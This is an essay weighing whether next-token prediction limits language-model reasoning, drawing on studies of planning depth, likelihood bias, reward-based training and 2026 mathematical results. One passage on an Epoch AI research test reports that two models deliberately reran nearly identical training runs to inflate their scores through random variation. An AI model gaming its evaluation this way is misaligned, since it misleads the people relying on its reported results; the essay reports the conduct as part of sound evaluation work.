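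Written reasoning can supply that guidance. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models for only the first step and varied how far ahead they had to look. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead but not four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps, and GPT-5.4, with examples in its prompt but no written reasoning, reached seven. Models trained to write out the backward trace before answering solved 20-step problems, the hardest in the study, after only 20 training updates. The paper also cites work by Saparov and colleagues in which small models learned to look at least 15 steps ahead without writing anything, because their training included easier problems.

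The puzzle is unusually hard to learn because its answers show no working and its training problems are all equally difficult. Ordinary text has many worked examples and problems of every difficulty. But people often publish only the finished product, and a novel doesn't record how its author planned the ending. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to write endings that follow from earlier chapters, but not to write earlier chapters with an ending in mind. They did not test this. Written reasoning helps with the puzzle, which suggests that such a model could still learn to plan if trained on authors' notes.

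### The pull of likely answers

Next-token training can also bias a model towards familiar text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better at a task when the right answer is likely text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. They asked GPT-4 to swap every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, which turns "She opened window the slowly" into an ordinary sentence. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time when the right answer was a likely sentence, but only 2% when it was a random series of words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words.

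Bayes' rule suggests an explanation. A predictor that is uncertain what the question requires combines how well each answer fits with how common that answer is in text. Suppose the correct answer fits 1,000 times better than a more familiar one, but the familiar one is 10,000 times as common. The predictor will give the familiar answer ten times the probability of the correct one. This is sensible when predicting how a document continues, but it is a flaw in a system meant to follow a rule exactly.

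Training a model to reason in writing seems to reduce the bias without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on similar tasks. The model did particularly well at swapping articles, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. Current models have had much more reward-based training than o1, so these figures may exaggerate the problem today, but they show that the effects of next-token training can persist in a finished model.

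### Whether an imitator can surpass people

A discovery is, almost by definition, something that existing text doesn't make likely. Ilya Sutskever claims that a next-token predictor could still go beyond humans. His argument depends on the idea that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the writers' thoughts and feelings. A model that has learned how people's characteristics lead to their behaviour could combine those characteristics in new ways, and so predict what someone far more capable than any real person would do.

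An imitator can get beyond its data in some ways, so the usual objection that it can't is false in its simple form. Suppose 60% of people answer each question correctly and the rest make various mistakes. A model that always gives the most common answer is then right every time, which may be better than any individual. This doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. A model can also combine facts from several fields when no single person has mastered them all.

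The training task isn't limited to human-level ability either. A person can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. Predicting those primes requires factoring the product, which is much harder than multiplying them. Likewise, a scientist writing a paper has already seen the result of the experiment, while the model has to predict it. A perfect predictor would therefore need abilities that the people who wrote its training text lacked. But the graph puzzle shows that training may not find a method even when that method would lower the loss.

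A better objection is that a model can't learn from text whether an untested idea is correct. Human writing is a very efficient source of what people have already learned about the world because it leaves out most of the work of learning it. If someone asks a model for the thoughts of an imaginary genius, the answer may be a real insight or something that only sounds like one, and either could be a plausible continuation. Telling them apart takes a proof, an experiment or some other test.

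In a debate with LeCun, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind cited models solving Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, The Decoder reports. This is good evidence that language models can do more than repeat text, though post-training may partly explain their success. Sutskever now says that AI is back in an "age of research", according to Transformer.

### What reward-based training adds

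Reward-based training supplies the missing test in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or draws out abilities the base model already has. Next-token prediction deserves more credit if the base model could already solve a problem occasionally, because prediction then produced the ability and reward made it reliable. If the base model could not solve it at all, prediction provided only a starting point.

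Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared reward-trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers also checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely got right. For 24 of them, it had produced at least one correct line of reasoning.

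A model that solves a problem with probability p in each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while its reward-trained version solves A in 90% and never solves B. Training raises the average success rate on a single attempt from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

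Yue and colleagues conclude that the reward-based methods of the time did not take models beyond the limits of their base models, but that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did. This counts in favour of next-token prediction, since training on written solutions normally uses that objective.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, reply that making single steps more reliable can amount to a new ability. By the same mathematics LeCun uses, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps only 0.24% of the time, but one that gets each step right 70% of the time completes them 17% of the time. To test this, they trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then gave them problems with two to five operations. After training, the models could solve some problems that they had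 failed in all 128 attempts before training. Success rates on these longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

Whether such an ability is new depends on how many attempts one allows. At 0.24% per attempt, a base model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 99% chance in 2,000. But with 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed in 36% of them. It would be misleading to say that the first model can already solve the problem. (As Yue's group acknowledges, choosing tokens at random would also find the solution eventually.)

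Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens that account for the improvement from reward training. On 120 problems from the AIME competition, a base model with 4 billion weights averaged 10.0% and its reward-trained version averaged 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%.

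These results give some support to both sides. The base model wrote 96% of the text, so it could already produce most of what a good solution required. However, the substituted tokens changed what it wrote next and nearly doubled the length of its answers. Making the base model's more probable answers even more probable did not consistently improve its results on these problems, so reward-based training did more than this.

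Studies of models' internal workings also have conflicting results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reward-based training changes a model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in reward-based training but a clear one by the end.

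*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that reward mostly improves reliability on problems the base model can already solve, but may lead to new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it. This seems the best reading of the evidence. It implies that the ability to carry out individual steps comes mostly from next-token prediction, and that reward-based training contributes more as problems get longer. The experiments mostly involved small models and fairly short training (100 steps in Wang's case), so they may understate what reward adds to the largest systems.

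### Discoveries in mathematics and a test in AI research

Two results from 2026 show how far such systems can get. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for a huge range of other hard problems. The theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

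These proofs show that a system first trained to predict text can make discoveries that go beyond what people have written. They are also strong evidence that LeCun's formula does not describe current systems, because a single uncorrected error can ruin a long proof. They do not show that prediction is the same thing as intelligence, or that it is enough by itself, since OpenAI's leading models also go through reward-based training.

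Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, whereas testing an idea in AI research can take days of computing and give an ambiguous result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access, to invent a better post-training method. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

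GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for slower training, and seems to have been copied from earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to inflate their scores through random variation, and their written reasoning shows that this was deliberate. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still did not match that method.

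Another study, described in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, points to a similar weakness. Agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. They ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, but the original authors reviewed both write-ups and rejected them. Automated reviews had warned the agents about many of the same problems, but the agents mostly continued in unpromising directions. This resembles the failure LeCun predicts, but the errors were in judgement rather than in single tokens.

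Both studies are mainly evidence about whether current systems are *generally* intelligent, because they show a weakness outside the fields where these systems do best. They are weaker evidence about next-token prediction itself, since all the models had also been post-trained. The Epoch test covers only one invention, and its authors expect rapid progress.

AI can also speed up research without being able to do all of it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the independent group METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast in October as a year earlier. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. The estimate is compatible with Epoch's result, because people can still choose the ideas while agents write the code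 and run the experiments. It is also hard to train AI to choose ideas by rewarding good choices, since it may take months to find out whether an idea was good.
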